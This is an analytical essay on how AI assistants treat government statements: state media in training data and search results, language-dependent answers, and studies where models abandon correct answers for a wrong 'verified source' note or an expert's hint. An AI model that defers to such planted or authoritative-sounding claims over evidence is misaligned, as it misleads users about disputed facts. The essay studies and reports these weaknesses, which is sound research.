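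The CDC page gave opposite answers within a few weeks, though both came from the same agency in the same democracy. A rule that sets trust by country, or even by institution, would give both versions equal weight. It is better to judge each version by how the agency arrived at it. The older one summarised published studies that anyone could read, while no finding explained the newer one, which went against the views of the agency's scientists. An assistant that cites the CDC on vaccines therefore needs to know the date of the page, and should consult the studies themselves.

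Partnership for Public Service's *Government’s historic role as trusted information source is under threat* lists other disputed statements:

- On covid.gov, the government states that COVID-19 most likely came from a Chinese laboratory, although scientists are deeply divided. The site may turn out to be right about the origin, but it overstates how much is known.
- A report on the energy department's site plays down human influence on the climate, contrary to the scientific consensus.
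- The homeland security department has claimed that nearly two million undocumented migrants "self-deported" in a single year, a figure that mystifies researchers.

The last of these resembles the inflated items in Martinez's data, because outsiders can't easily count people who leave without telling anyone.

American institutions made these statements easy to challenge, though they did not prevent them. Reporters described the CDC's change within days, scientists could point to the published research, and fact-checkers publicly checked the president's remarks. A model that retrieves this criticism along with the official page can give a good answer, but in a country without such critics, it might find only the page.

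### Regime, subject or institution

The best argument for judging denials by regime is that people often know nothing else. A user may ask about a ministry the assistant has never encountered, in a country whose government controls the courts and newspapers. The regime should be considered because the features that deter lying tend to occur together, and Martinez found a large average difference between democracies and autocracies.

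But differences within a country can be larger than those between regimes. In the earlier invented examples, one government's denials had a ratio of 60 for a bank rumour and 1.19 for deaths in custody. The ratios for the two countries at the start of this section were much closer, at 4.75 and 1.19.

Suppose an autocracy's weather agency denies a rumour that a typhoon will strike tomorrow. We might guess that it would deny 90% of such rumours when they are false and 2% when they are true, since the storm would expose a false denial within a day and the government wants its ports ready. The denial is then 45 times as likely if the rumour is false, so a rumour that was 50% likely to be true falls to about 2%. Now suppose a democracy's defence ministry denies that an air strike killed civilians. If it would deny 95% of false reports and 60% of true ones, the denial is only about 1.6 times as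 likely if the report is false, so a report that was 50% likely to be true falls only to about 39%.

The weather agency earns this trust because it has little reason to lie about tomorrow's storm and would be found out if it did. If the storm kills hundreds and the agency denies that it failed to warn them, its denial deserves much less trust because it now has a reputation to protect. In a democracy, political pressure can also make an agency's statements less trustworthy. In September 2019 President Trump said that Hurricane Dorian threatened Alabama, and the local office of the National Weather Service said that it did not. Days later the Weather Service's parent agency criticised the local office in an unsigned statement.

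A defender of the regime rule could reply that one authority clears every statement in a tightly run autocracy, which is a good reason to give the name of the institution less weight there. The subject of the denial still matters, because the governments in Martinez's study were careful with trade figures even though they controlled their statistics offices. An assistant should therefore start with what the government would gain by lying and who else could check. It can then use regime type to help guess whether anyone who checked would be free to publish what they found.

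The table applies the same questions to particular bodies. Its information on which ministries are responsible for the Malaysian and Singaporean sites comes from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation.

| Body | Control | Evidence used | Legal powers | Known record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIB Fact Check, India | Information ministry | Official sources, including the ministry concerned | Labels only, since a court struck down the 2023 rule; appeal pending | Useful on scams; some proven errors; overall error rate unknown |
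| Information ministry's fact-checker, Pakistan | Information ministry | Rarely shown | Labels claims; its posts call fake news illegal | All 17 posts studied were political and pro-government |
| Factually, Singapore | Founded by the communications ministry | Mostly government information | Ministers can order corrections under a separate law | Little propaganda at first; later targeted critics personally |
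| Sebenarnya.my, Malaysia | Communications ministry | Mostly statements from official agencies | Labels claims; Malaysia repealed its 2018 fake news law | No propagandistic abuse in Schuldt's study |
| Anti-Fake News Center, Thailand | Government | Mostly answers from official agencies | Labels claims; the state can prosecute false posts under other laws | No propagandistic abuse in Schuldt's study |
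| War on Fakes, Russia | ANO Dialog, close to the Kremlin | Selected images and links; unnamed writers | None itself; the state can jail people for "false" reports about the army | Many false and contradictory claims about the war |
| GFCN, Russia | Founded by TASS and ANO Dialog | Varies; DW found faulty sourcing | None | False survey figures alongside trivial checks |
| CDC vaccine-safety page, United States | Health department | Published studies until November 2025; the new text departs from them | None over other people's speech | Reversed its position on autism without new evidence of a link |

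## How government accounts enter training data and search results

An assistant can weigh a denial against the evidence for a story only if both are in its training data or search results. A government that controls its country's news outlets can influence what appears in those sources without dealing with an AI company. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, May 2026) is the most thorough test of this influence. Its six studies trace state text from the web into models' answers, with China as the main example.

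### From state news to a model's answers

The first study looked for state text in CulturaX, a public collection of web pages for training language models, because companies don't disclose their own training data. The researchers compared 189.5 million Chinese-language documents with news articles that the Chinese state had scripted and with articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, a Communist Party study app. According to *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, a page on the paper's companion site, they split each document into runs of five words and counted a document as a match if its similarity to a state article reached 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

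About 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched, roughly 41 times the share that comes from Chinese Wikipedia. The rate was far higher among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, and peaked at 24% for terms about the Party's plenums, the meetings of its Central Committee. A match only means shared wording, so the method might also pick up an article that quotes state news at length to criticise it.

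Only about 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, according to UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say*. Other sites had reposted or reused the rest, so a developer who removed every official site from the training data would miss most of this text. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers tried to keep out Russian propaganda by both excluding sites linked to Russian state-controlled media and filtering Russian-language text by topic. The topic filter can catch copies on ordinary pages, though it may also remove independent reporting on the same subjects.

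Companies may not have trained their commercial models on the text in a public collection, so the second study tested whether such models had memorized phrases from state media. The researchers gave the models the first half of distinctive phrases. The models completed 3% to 10% of them almost word for word, at least as often as they completed phrases from ordinary Chinese web pages. This is indirect but fairly good evidence that the companies had trained on state text or copies of it.

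The third study, *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, is the only one that shows cause and effect. The researchers took Llama-2-13b, a model whose developer lets others modify it, and trained copies of it further on either scripted state news, other state-controlled news or general Chinese web text. They then asked each copy about Chinese leaders, institutions and politics. After training on just 6,400 scripted articles, the copy gave the more pro-government answer in nearly 80% of comparisons with the original model, where 50% would mean no difference. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable to the government, but by less. The effect extended to questions in other languages, most strongly those with writing systems similar to Chinese, such as Japanese.

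In an example from Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, researchers asked the original and retrained models in Chinese whether China was an autocracy. The original model answered that it was, while the retrained model answered that it was not and that China's socialist system was a form of democracy.

We can't apply the 80% figure to commercial models, because the experiment added the state articles last, and the researchers caution that recently added documents influence a model more. The experiment also didn't remove any criticism from the training data, whereas censorship keeps criticism off the web as well as filling it with official text.

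In the fourth and fifth studies, the researchers put the same questions to commercial models in Chinese and in English. Nine people compared GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which language each had come from. For questions about China, they rated the answer to the Chinese-language version as more favourable 75.3% of the time. For other questions, the figure was no different from chance, which counts against the idea that the model was simply more positive in Chinese. The pattern also held for real users' questions, taken from Chinese question-and-answer sites and from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations.

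These comparisons hold the model and the question constant, but changing the language can alter more than the share of state text behind an answer. A company might tune its model differently for Chinese speakers. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025) helps with this problem by comparing two ways of writing the same language. It found that models gave more opinionated answers to prompts in Traditional characters, standard in Taiwan and Hong Kong, than to prompts in Simplified characters, standard in mainland China. This is consistent with the source of the training text affecting the answers, although a more opinionated answer isn't necessarily more critical of Beijing.

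The last study covered 37 countries whose national language is spoken mainly within their borders. The researchers asked about 135 political questions for each country, in English and in the national language. The less free a country's press, the more the national-language answers favoured its government compared with the English ones. In countries with a free press, the answers differed little, and the national-language ones were sometimes slightly less favourable. This is a correlation, and countries with less press freedom may differ in other relevant ways, such as how much text exists in their languages. The Chinese evidence makes state control a plausible explanation elsewhere, but nobody has run the training experiment for the other countries.

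### Do newer models show the same pattern?

The researchers ran the original audits in 2023 and 2024 on models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. Companies had largely retired these models by the time the paper appeared, so the researchers repeated the tests on newer ones. In *Model Audit*, they put 828 questions to nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. All nine still answered more favourably about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. *Cross-National Audit* also found that the link with press freedom persisted.

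The newer models also recited more state phrases, according to *Memorization Evidence*. Part of the increase may come from a change in the test, because the researchers told only the newer models to continue the text without comment. Larger models tend to memorise more, however, so some increase was likely anyway.

A model can be biased even if its answers differ little between languages. When judges compared Chinese and English answers about China from DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, they rated the Chinese version more favourable only 59% of the time, because the English answers were already strongly pro-China. *Cross-Model Audit* detects this kind of bias by comparing different models in the same language. By that measure, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most pro-China of the nine models in both Chinese and English.

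The reruns use AI models as judges and leave out questions that a model refused to answer in either language. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused a third of the questions in the 37-country test, so its result there covers only the subjects it answered questions about.

Margaret Roberts, one of the researchers, told UC San Diego that the findings are not evidence that AI companies set out to please governments, or that governments controlled their media with chatbots in mind. But in *Good Authority*, she and her colleagues expect governments to try to influence models deliberately, if they are not already doing so.

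### Why state-controlled outlets make up more of the available state media

A government can also gain influence over training data when other publishers withdraw from it. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) present WorldStateMedia, a dataset of 118 million state-media articles in 114 languages, which they released in October 2026. They extracted the articles from FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two public collections of web text for training models. The dataset contains 58 million different pages, some of which appear more than once because crawlers, the programs that copy web pages, returned to them over the years.

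"State media" here covers any outlet with government ownership, funding or control. Li and colleagues divide these outlets into state-controlled media, where a government directs the editorial line, and independent outlets such as the BBC. Among English-language state-media pages, the share from state-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025.

Most of the increase came in two jumps. In 2016 the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled, while the number from independent outlets held steady. From late 2024 the number of independent pages fell to a fraction of what it had been, which Li and colleagues attribute to publishers blocking crawlers.

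Other reputable publishers have done the same. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, studied robots.txt files, which websites use to state which crawlers may copy their pages. Among sites with such a file, 60% of reputable news sites barred at least one AI crawler, up from 23% in September 2023. Only 9.1% of misinformation sites did so. Reputable outlets have good commercial reasons to protect their work, but a government that wants its account to spread has good reason to leave its pages open.

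The 93% figure is a share of state-media pages, not of all English web pages. Controlled and independent state media together fell from 0.36% of English pages in 2013 to 0.19% in 2025. Multiplying the two sets of figures shows that controlled outlets' share of all English pages rose only slightly, from about 0.14% to 0.18%, while independent outlets' share fell from about 0.22% to 0.01%. Training data drawn from these pages would therefore contain about as much controlled state media as before, but far less text from independent outlets like the BBC.

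The exact size of the change also depends on which year's ratings one uses to label the outlets. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 ratings to every year, which makes Voice of America a controlled outlet throughout, although the raters reclassified its parent agency only in 2025. With the 2022 ratings, the controlled share rises from 33% to 82%.

State media make up far more of the web in some smaller languages. They supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2 and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones, and more than half of those pages come from controlled outlets. The figure for Chinese is only 0.2%. Waight and colleagues found 1.64%, but they searched a different collection and looked for state wording on any site, so they also found copies. Li and colleagues counted only pages on the outlets' own sites.

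The dataset is of little use for estimating how much Indian government material models were trained on. Li and colleagues warn that it underrepresents India, whose state media consist mainly of radio and television. It also covers only news outlets' websites, so it leaves out social media posts such as PIB Fact Check's.

### A retrieval experiment on disputed territories

Li and colleagues also tested what happens when a model reads state media while answering a question. They put 720 questions to four models from 2024: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Command-R and Llama 3.1 8B. Each question asked which country one of 251 disputed territories belongs to. The question about Crimea, for example, came in Russian, Ukrainian and English.

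In one setup, the search covered only state media from the country linked to the question's language, so a question in Russian returned articles from Russian state media. In another, it covered state media from every country that claimed the territory. The researchers tested each setup with articles in the countries' own languages and again with articles their state media had published in English.

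Searching one country's media moved answers towards that country's claims, most strongly when the articles were in English. To measure the bias, the researchers compared how often answers agreed with Wikipedia when questions were in the controlling country's language and when they were in the other claimants' languages. With English articles from a single country, one rate of agreement was more than twice the other for Llama and Command-R.

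It is not clear why the English articles had more effect. They may be more one-sided because governments write them for foreigners, or the same position may influence models more when it is in English. Either way, an assistant can't avoid state influence just by searching in English. In the researchers' separate comparison of controlled outlets, Russia had 215,984 English-language articles and Ukraine had 4,066. A Russian article in that collection says that Crimea "rejoined Russia", while a Ukrainian one says that Russia annexed it.

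When the search covered every claimant, all four models answered more consistently across languages, but their English answers agreed with Wikipedia less often than in any other arrangement. Across all the arrangements, searching state media lowered agreement with Wikipedia in 8 of 16 tests and raised it in 2, while searching Wikipedia itself raised it in 7 of 8. The Wikipedia result is partly circular, because Wikipedia was also the answer key. Disagreeing with Wikipedia about who owns a disputed island also isn't always a factual error. Still, the experiment suggests that giving a model both sides makes its answers more consistent without necessarily making them more accurate.

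### Which outlets assistants cite

In *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (October 2026), Carragher examined which news sites seven AI systems cite. In the largest dataset, the systems showed no preference for state-controlled outlets. But when users asked in their country's national language, the systems cited that country's state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with the same share of web traffic.

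The first result comes from answers to English questions collected by Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing tools, so it could not reveal a preference that appears only when people ask in Russian or Chinese. The second comes from Search Arena, a collection of real users' questions in which about 40% of the prompts are not in English. Of the citations to outlets from the same countries, 16.7% went to state-controlled media when people asked in the national language, compared with 6.0% when they asked in English.

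This explanation also fits the 37-country study, in which the pro-government tilt appeared when the researchers asked questions in the national language instead of English. Carragher found no tilt with the English questions, even when looking only at outlets that publish in other languages. The tilt seems to depend on the language of the question, not the language of the outlet.

But the users' questions were not translations of one another, so the comparison can't show that the same question would bring up different sources in the two languages. People who ask in Chinese may be more likely to ask about local policies, on which state outlets publish the most. Waight and colleagues did use the same questions in both languages, but they measured tone, not citations.

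Overall, the systems cited state-controlled outlets almost exactly as often as the outlets' web traffic would predict (1.01 times the expected rate), so the figure of 1.65 also does not mean that they over-cited state media. They cited the matched commercial outlets at only 0.61 times the expected rate. Paywalls and blocked crawlers might explain part of that shortfall, but Carragher did not test this.

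| Country | Citations to its own outlets | Of these, to state-controlled media | State-controlled: actual ÷ expected from traffic | Matched commercial: actual ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,037 | 233 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| China | 689 | 158 | 1.37 | 0.59 |
| Vietnam | 625 | 16 | 3.46 | 0.57 |
| Czech Republic | 55 | 11 | 5.69 | 0.17 |
| Hungary | 55 | 0 | 0.00 | 1.51 |
| All 16 countries | 2,961 | not given | 1.01 | 0.61 |

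Russia and China account for more than half of all the citations and nearly all of the citations to state-controlled media. The evidence is much weaker if each country counts equally. State outlets received more citations than expected in seven of the ten countries that Carragher could test this way, which could easily be chance. Carragher describes the findings on AI systems as hypotheses for further work.

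### How the language of a question changes the answer

A July 2026 audit of 11 chatbots shows that a change of sources can lead to a false answer. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports the audit, which tested the chatbots on ten false pro-China claims for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. When asked ordinary questions, the chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% of the time in English.

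One claim was that eight million Taiwanese citizens had signed a petition to impeach President Lai Ching-te. Mistral's assistant said there was no credible evidence of this when asked in English, but when asked in Mandarin, it confirmed the petition and cited Xinhua, China's state news agency. Mistral told NewsGuard that it filters its training data for disinformation and blocks untrustworthy sites during conversations.

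The audit is small. The difference between 33% and 24% is about 20 answers out of 220 in each language, and all the answers concern the same ten claims. The pattern also isn't universal, since ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's Pi did slightly worse in English.

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 questions about same-day BBC stories in February 2026. The chatbots did worst in Hindi, with 79% of answers correct compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages. When they answered Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. Someone in India who asks in Hindi about a story that PIB Fact Check has denied may therefore get an answer based on English pages and miss local reporting that supports or contradicts the denial.

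Assistants may also find fewer sources of any kind in languages other than English. In *Sources of Truth* (2026), a study of mental health questions, AI systems cited an average of 12.3 sources in English and 9.2 in other languages. ChatGPT cited no sources for a third of its answers in Twi, a language of Ghana. If the same happens with news, an assistant that finds only one or two pages could easily miss either the original report or the denial.

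Models tend to cite pages in the user's language when they have a choice, according to *Linguistic Nepotism* (2025). *MLAIRE* (2026) points out good reasons to prefer such pages: users can read them, and models answer more accurately when the passage and the question are in the same language. An assistant could keep these benefits by searching in several languages and answering in the user's own.

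### What this means for official denials

None of these studies tested whether models treat official denials as true. Waight and colleagues measured how favourably models described governments, but a model could describe a government favourably and still label its denial false. Li and colleagues measured answers about territory, and Carragher counted citations. NewsGuard's audit comes closest, but it tested false stories spread by state media or their supporters, not governments' denials of true stories. To test this directly, researchers would need to collect denials that later proved false and ask models about the original reports in several languages.

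The studies identify two ways a denial could gain more influence than it deserves. One is copying, because many of the copies in a model's training data may be on pages that don't look official. Brandon Stewart, another of the researchers, told Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) that language models "separate the message from the messenger". A model might then repeat the denial as fact without attributing it to the ministry. The copies still count as one piece of evidence, but a model can't discount them if it can't tell where they came from. An assistant that searches the web can do better by comparing the wording and dates of the pages and tracing them to the original statement.

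The other is the language of the question, which can determine whether an assistant finds the evidence against a denial. In the earlier custody example, the ministry's denial lowered the probability of the newspaper's report from 80% to 77%. Suppose a user asks in a language in which the government controls most outlets, and the search finds the denial but not the newspaper's report. Knowing only that somebody has made an allegation, the assistant might give it a 30% probability before considering the denial, which would lower that to 27%. The assistant weighs the denial correctly in both cases, but it tells one user that the report is probably true and the other that it is probably false.

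## How models respond to official sources and claims of authority

An assistant that finds both a news report and the government's denial of it faces a knowledge conflict, a disagreement between two documents or between a document and what the model learned in training. To study how models settle such conflicts, several research groups have kept a claim the same and changed who makes it. Most of the models they tested show source deference, meaning they accept a claim more readily when it comes from an authoritative source.

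### How models rank different kinds of source

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about invented people, buildings, companies and events. One table might give a woman's birth date as 4 May and another as 9 June. Both dates were equally plausible, and the models couldn't have learned either from training because the woman did not exist. The researchers also invented the sources, which could be government offices (such as a town's civil registry), local newspapers, named people or social media users.

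Each model answered with and without the sources, and the researchers compared the two results:

source preference = probability of fact A with sources named − probability of fact A with no sources named

Suppose a model gives the May date a 50% chance when neither table has a source, and a 70% chance when the May table comes from the civil registry and the June table from a newspaper. The model's preference for the registry is then 20 percentage points. The researchers averaged this figure over all the pairs and showed the tables in both orders, because models tend to favour whatever appears in a certain position.

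All 13 models preferred a fact with a source to one without. Overall, they ranked government first, newspapers second and individuals last, and 11 of the 13 put both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference. Asking a model which of two sources is more credible is an imperfect guide to which it will favour. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the model's stated preference was the opposite of the one shown in its answers.

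When two tables conflict and there is no other evidence, the best answer is often that nobody can tell which is right. When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", seven of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 3% when the tables had no sources. The highest average was 59%, for a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. Naming the sources changed these figures only slightly for most models, and 11 of the 13 still produced the same ranking of sources. Many of these models would therefore take a side in a dispute that an assistant should report as unresolved.

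Models are much worse at telling a good source from a bad one of the same kind. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for figures such as a country's pupil-teacher ratio in a given year. They then showed the models figures attributed to 132 real news sites with known reliability ratings. The models revised their answers more for the reliable site than for the unreliable one in only 51% to 52% of comparisons, where chance is 50%, and newer and larger models did no better. They responded about twice as strongly to a site's popularity as to its reliability, though both effects were small.

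The two results are compatible. A model can tell from an office's name that it belongs to a government, but to judge a news site it has to know the site's record. If the same is true of governments, a model may give every ministry extra weight for being official, without separating those with good records from those with bad ones. This is a guess, because Ashkinaze and colleagues tested no government sources.

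### Repetition can outweigh authority

Schuster and colleagues then set a government office against social media users, the sources that the models had ranked highest and lowest, and gave the users' version more support. They did this in three ways:

| Support for the social media version | Average change in source preference |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with an identical table | 34 points |
| Two users, named above a single table | 6 points |
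| One user, whose table appears twice | 30 points |

Whenever the table appeared twice, all 13 models switched from preferring the government's version to preferring the users'. When two users shared one table, the models still preferred the government's version. This is roughly the reverse of what the evidence warrants, because a second witness can add information that a repeated table can't.

A model could give an official denial more weight both because of its source and because news agencies have copied it onto many pages. Schuster and colleagues did not measure that combination, since they repeated the weaker source's version. Repetition could also work against a government, by leading a model to favor a widely copied scam message over an accurate denial that appears once.

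Telling the models to assess the credibility of the sources and to ignore simple repetition reduced the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. The researchers had more success when they trained a copy of Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models in the study. The original saw each pair of tables once, while the copy saw the same pair with one table repeated and was trained to match the original's probabilities. A smaller part of the training, weighted at 20%, kept the copy's answers close to the original's when nothing was repeated.

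The researchers then tested the trained copy with a prompt that also told it to consider credibility. When they set a government source against a table with no source, the effect of repetition fell 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55, and the copy kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. It had trained only on newspapers and named people, so what it learned carried over to other kinds of source.

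This method makes a model stick to its original ranking, whether or not the ranking is sound. In the test against social media users, the preference for government rose from 3.4 to 9.1 points. A simpler remedy is to delete duplicate documents before the model reads them. Schuster and colleagues accept that this would work for their identical tables, but real copies differ in wording, and deleting them without regard to source could remove an independent report along with a reprint.

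### When a "verified source" contradicts a correct answer

The models in those repetition tests had no prior information to weigh against the sources. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) examined what happens when a model can already answer correctly. They asked eight models trivia questions with and without a note that read "According to the verified source, the answer is X", where X was wrong, and counted how many of each model's correct answers changed to X when the note was added.

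The note flipped about 45% of correct answers from GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5, 63% to 83% from four other open-weight models, and 88% from Grok 4.20, but only 0.6% from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's figure is less certain because only 77% of its responses contained a usable answer, compared with more than 90% for every other model. Kumar and Chopra still treat its resistance as real.

In all five open-weight models, a hedged suggestion flipped the fewest answers and the "verified" note flipped the most. The speaker usually mattered as well as the wording. Kumar and Chopra compared the note with a user who wrote "I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure the answer is X". For GPT-5.4, the note raised the share of wrong answers by 34.5 percentage points, while the user's claim lowered it by 3.1. For Grok 4.20, the note raised it by 79.6 points and the user's claim by 0.8. At least in this version, Grok,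 which X users ask about disputed stories, largely ignored a self-declared expert but usually gave way to an unnamed "verified source". The difference between the note and the user's claim was smaller in Qwen3.5 and OLMo-3.1, and OLMo-2 responded about equally to both.

In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) added a line to exam questions in mathematics, law and medicine stating which answer a person favoured, and varied that person's rank. In medicine, the person ranged from a first-year student to a board-certified physician. On one set of medical questions, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 got 54% right without a hint, 92% with a correct hint from the physician, and 19% with a wrong hint from the physician. A wrong hint from the first-year student lowered the score only to 52%.

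Most of the 11 models showed a similar pattern, with some odd exceptions. A correct hint from the first-year student lowered DeepSeek-R1's score by 13 points, and a wrong one raised Qwen-2.5-14B's score on the same questions by 18 points. These results suggest that any extra line can disturb a small model's answers, whoever the line mentions. Mammen and colleagues' test can't establish their conclusion that reasoning models are just as susceptible. Such models normally work through a problem in writing before answering, but the researchers read each answer directly from the model's probabilities for the option letters, which gave the model no chance to reason.

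Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, examined the internals of three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters as they answered medical licensing questions. On questions the models otherwise got right, a wrong hint from a board-certified physician cut accuracy to between 15% and 34%. The same hint from a first-year student had almost no effect.

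To see what happened to the correct answer, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads information from a model's internal state. Without a hint, the probe identified the correct option in Gemma-2-9B more than 90% of the time. On questions where the physician's hint had changed the model's answer, its accuracy fell to about 5% in the model's later layers. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the hinted answer had replaced the correct one rather than just making it harder to read.

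Joswin and colleagues call this "knowledge erasure", but one of their examples suggests that some of the knowledge remains. When Gemma wrote out its reasoning, it correctly worked out what a diabetic patient's urine test would show, but then picked the physician's option, which contradicted that reasoning. An assistant might likewise set out the evidence about a disputed story in full and still end with a verdict that the evidence doesn't support.

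The position of a claim in the prompt can also affect whether models defer to it. Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering*, gave five models multiple-choice questions along with a short biography of an invented expert and the expert's wrong answer. The models adopted the wrong answer 2.6 to 9.9 percentage points more often when the claim came later in the prompt, closer to where the model had to respond. The direction of the effect is clearer than its cause, because the paper's main text and appendix disagree about whether the earlier position was before the question or only before the biography.

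Nguyen and colleagues also estimated how much each word contributed to an answer. In four of the five models, the claim itself made up a larger share of the expert text's influence when the model gave in than when it resisted. The researchers conclude that models respond more to assertive claims than to credentials. The two medical studies changed only the expert's title and found that higher titles had larger effects. These findings could still both be right if stating an answer influences a model by itself and a title strengthens that influence.

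### Source deference and agreement with the user

Deferring to a wrong source looks much like sycophancy, which usually means deferring to a wrong user. If a single internal mechanism produced both, training a model to stop one should also stop the other. Kumar and Chopra used open-weight models, whose internal workings researchers can inspect and alter, to test whether the two behaviors have separate mechanisms.

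As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Kumar and Chopra averaged the activations for questions that came with a wrong source's note, then subtracted the average for the same questions without it. The result is a direction, the typical change in the numbers when a source endorses an answer. They found a direction for a user's endorsement in the same way. To remove a direction v, scaled to length 1, from a set of activations h, they subtracted the part of h that lies along it:

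h′ = h − (h · v) v

If h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), removing the component of h along v leaves (0, 4). The first number no longer carries any information, and the second is unchanged.

The table shows how removing each direction changed the share of questions on which the model agreed with the wrong answer, in percentage points.

| Model | Direction removed | Agreement with a wrong source | Agreement with a wrong user |
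|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1 | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1 | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

In Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS, removing the source direction mainly reduced agreement with sources, while removing the user direction mainly reduced agreement with users. Removing the source direction made GPT-OSS agree with wrong users slightly more often, so it did not simply make the model more accurate. The two effects were less distinct in OLMo-3.1, where removing the source direction reduced agreement with users about as much as removing the user direction did. Kumar and Chopra draw no conclusion about a fourth model, OLMo-2, because removing a direction linked to its general assistant persona had as large an effect as removing the source direction.

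The source and user directions are nearly parallel, so the two tendencies probably overlap considerably. In a second experiment, the researchers isolated the difference between them. They kept the prompt the same and shifted the activations from the pattern for a source's claim towards the pattern for a user's claim. This closed 55% to 61% of the gap between how readily the three models accepted the two kinds of claim.

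These results give a reason to expect source deference to survive training against sycophancy, which teaches a model to judge a user's claims on their merits. If that training mainly changes the user-specific part of the mechanism, the model will still defer to sources, just as removing the user direction lowered agreement with wrong sources by at most 11 points. GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 fit this account, since both resisted the user and followed the source. But Kumar and Chopra did not train any model against sycophancy, and altering a model's activations differs from retraining it.

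Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) provide a second reason in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. Using 13 versions from five model families, they compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with later versions trained to act as assistants. They also dealt with a weakness of flip rates. An answer flips only if a claim's influence exceeds the model's initial confidence, so a more confident model flips less often even if the claim influences it just as much.

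Their alternative measure, which they call push, compares the odds before and after the claim. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 80% and a particular wrong answer 10%, so the odds are 8 to 1. After a professor endorses the wrong answer, the probabilities are 60% and 30%, or 2 to 1. The model hasn't flipped, but the professor's statement has divided the odds by 4. Push is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. The factor of 4 plays the same role as the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule, so push measures how strongly the model treats the claim as evidence.

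In base models, a professor's statement or the user's own opinion divided the odds by an extra factor of roughly 3 compared with a neutral sentence that only mentioned the option. In the finished assistants from three of the five families, that extra factor was roughly 7 to 55. However, the models' ranking of the speakers barely changed, and the direction was the same in 196 of 200 comparisons between base models and their finished versions. Models therefore seem to learn this ranking mostly from the text they first train on, and later training mainly changes how strongly they act on it.

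Giving way in conversation, by contrast, appears to come from the training that turns a base model into an assistant. When researchers replied to a correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," base models mostly kept their answers, but every assistant abandoned correct answers more often than its base model did. When the user instead suggested a specific wrong answer in the second message, the assistants adopted it 61% to 100% of the time, compared with 12% to 52% when the suggestion came with the original question.

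This doesn't quite match Kumar and Chopra's distinction between sources and users, because Yao and colleagues found that deference to a user's opinion also starts in base models if the opinion comes with the question. But it suggests that an assistant may handle a denial differently depending on when it arrives. None of these experiments tested a user who answers a correct verdict with "but the ministry says this is fake", which combines an official source with an objection.

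The two papers differ on who influences models more. Yao and colleagues found that a user who insisted on an answer moved models more than a professor did, whereas most of Kumar and Chopra's models followed the source more than the user. The wording may explain this, since "I insist" is stronger than "I'm pretty sure", and "verified" suggests someone has checked the answer. Unlike Kumar and Chopra, Yao and colleagues also mainly used older models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and had them choose from lettered options instead of writing answers.

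They also found that just naming an option ("One of the listed options is B") had at least half the effect of the professor's endorsement. This suggests that stating an answer has an effect of its own, so an assistant could move slightly towards a government's version of events simply because that version appears in its search results.

### Reducing deference inside the model

The same techniques can make models less deferential. When Kumar and Chopra removed an authority direction based on both correct and wrong endorsements, Qwen3.5's agreement with wrong sources on trivia questions fell from 42.7% to 5.2%. Agreement fell by 16 to 30 points in GPT-OSS and the two OLMo models and hardly changed in Gemma-4. A standard method for reducing sycophancy had less effect, lowering agreement by 3 to 17 points in the three models where they tried it.

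Removing the authority direction did not detectably lower scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, but the tests were too small to rule out drops of 6 to 14 points. Kumar and Chopra did not check whether the altered models could still learn from a source that was right. This is a serious gap for official denials, because a model that ignored all sources would also ignore a state bank's accurate warning about a scam.

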